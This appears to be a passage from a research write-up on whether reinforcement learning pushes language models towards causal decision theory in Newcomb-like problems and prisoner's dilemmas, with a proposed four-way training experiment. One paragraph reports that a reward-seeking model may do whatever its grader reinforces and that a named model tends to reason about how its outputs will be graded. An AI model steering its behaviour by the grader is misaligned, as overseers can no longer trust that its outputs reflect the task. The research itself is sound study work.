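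The researchers calculate that EDT can also recommend defecting here to an agent that is unsure of its own policy. Suppose the agent considers every probability of cooperating between 0 and 1 equally likely. The chance that its copy cooperates then rises to 2/3 if the agent cooperates and falls to 1/3 if it defects. Cooperating is worth 2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · 1 = 1/3, and defecting is worth 1/3 · 2 = 2/3.

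In some scenarios, a lone defector got 10 instead of 2. If both copies cooperate with probability c, each has an expected payoff of 9c − 8c², which is highest at about c = 0.56. Even an updateless agent would therefore defect some of the time, so a fall in cooperation from 100% is not by itself a sign of CDT.

The researchers stress that they chose a very simple environment to make the effect easy to observe, and they have no good estimate of its size in commercial training. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the effect, since the model still answered just under 90% of DTBench's skill questions correctly.

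### Does exploration lead to CDT?

Some forum writers expect reinforcement learning to push most agents towards CDT, because agents have to explore. An agent that never tries an option can't discover that it misjudged that option, so engineers make agents sometimes choose at random.

But a random choice gives no evidence about a predictor that has read only the agent's policy, or about a copy that randomises separately. The rewards from such trials let the learner compare acts with everything else held fixed, as CDT does. Bell and colleagues proved that learners that use action values can converge only to policies that are ratifiable in this sense.

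Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, argues that a reward-seeking language model would probably carry CDT over to other problems. A model that has learned to do whatever the grader reinforces would also defect in a new game if it expected the same kind of grading. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 already tends to reason about how its outputs will be graded, though this has only modest effects on its behaviour.

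One weakness of the argument is that it assumes the variation comes from one policy trying different acts. Suppose a network instead learns from the pooled records of many agents. Half of them one-box 90% of the time and half 10% of the time, and the predictor fills the opaque box as often as the agent one-boxes. The transparent box holds 5, and the opaque box holds 10 when filled. Any of these agents would earn 5 more by two-boxing, whatever the opaque box contains. But 90% of the one-boxing in the records comes from the agents who usually one-box, so the average reward is 8.2 after one-boxing and 6.8 after two-boxing. A network that chose by these averages would one-box. If the records also showed which kind of agent each came from, two-boxing would have the higher average for both kinds.

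Pretraining text is pooled in a similar way, because it describes the choices of many people. Adding noise to a network's weights during training also creates variation between policies. Participants in the discussion of the Kimi experiment thought this might reinforce one-boxing, depending on the numbers.

What training reinforces also depends on how acts are graded. Crediting each act with both players' points reinforces cooperation, as with the two copies in the last section, and the Kimi researchers think AI companies probably use a shared reward when they train teams of agents. Oesterheld showed that if an overseer scores the act without seeing the outcome, the result depends on the overseer's own decision theory.

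Finally, the prediction is hard to reconcile with the trend on DTBench, where more capable models agree less with CDT even though developers train them with reinforcement learning. One of the benchmark's developers takes this as evidence that companies do not yet do much of the multi-agent training that would favour CDT. Another commenter noted that models might act as CDT recommends and still endorse a different theory when asked. DTBench alone can't rule this out, because models answer its attitude questions by giving recommendations and opinions, with nothing at stake for them.

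### An experiment that would separate the causes

No study has yet isolated what gradient-based reinforcement learning does to a network's decisions in new Newcomb-like problems. The Kimi experiment comes closest, but it does not separate the effect of how the researchers assigned credit from the effect of learning to defect. A better test would train copies of one model on the same scenarios in four ways:

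| Training | Behaviour it favours |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement on the player's own points | Defecting |
| Reinforcement on both players' points | Cooperating |
| Supervised training on bare choices, without reasoning | Defecting |
| Reinforcement with random rewards | Neither |

If the supervised model moves towards CDT as much as the model trained on its own points, learning to defect is enough to explain the shift. If it moves less, reinforcement has a further effect, perhaps because it also rewards the reasoning that led to each choice. Training with random rewards would show how much answers drift under any training. Each version would need several runs.

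The theories should disagree on the test problems, and a memorised answer should not be enough to solve them. With $1,000 in the transparent box and $1,000,000 in the opaque one, EDT recommends one-boxing once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. With $1,001 in the opaque box, that threshold rises to 99.95%. CDT recommends two-boxing at any accuracy if the contents of the box are already fixed. A network that reasons by EDT should change its choice at the right accuracy for payoffs that were not in its training data. Some test problems should have no other player and no greedier option, so that a general shift towards selfishness isn't mistaken for a shift towards CDT.

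Researchers could check a network's reasoning by looking for its internal estimate of how strongly its copy's act depends on its own. If they artificially raised that estimate, a network that reasons by EDT should cooperate more, while one that reasons by CDT should not change its behavior.

Researchers should run the whole experiment twice, starting once from a model fresh out of pretraining and once from the same model after instruction tuning. If the model is small enough, they could also repeat the pretraining on text with all discussion of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma removed. If reinforcement on the player's own points still led that model to two-box, the behavior could not have come from arguments in its training text.
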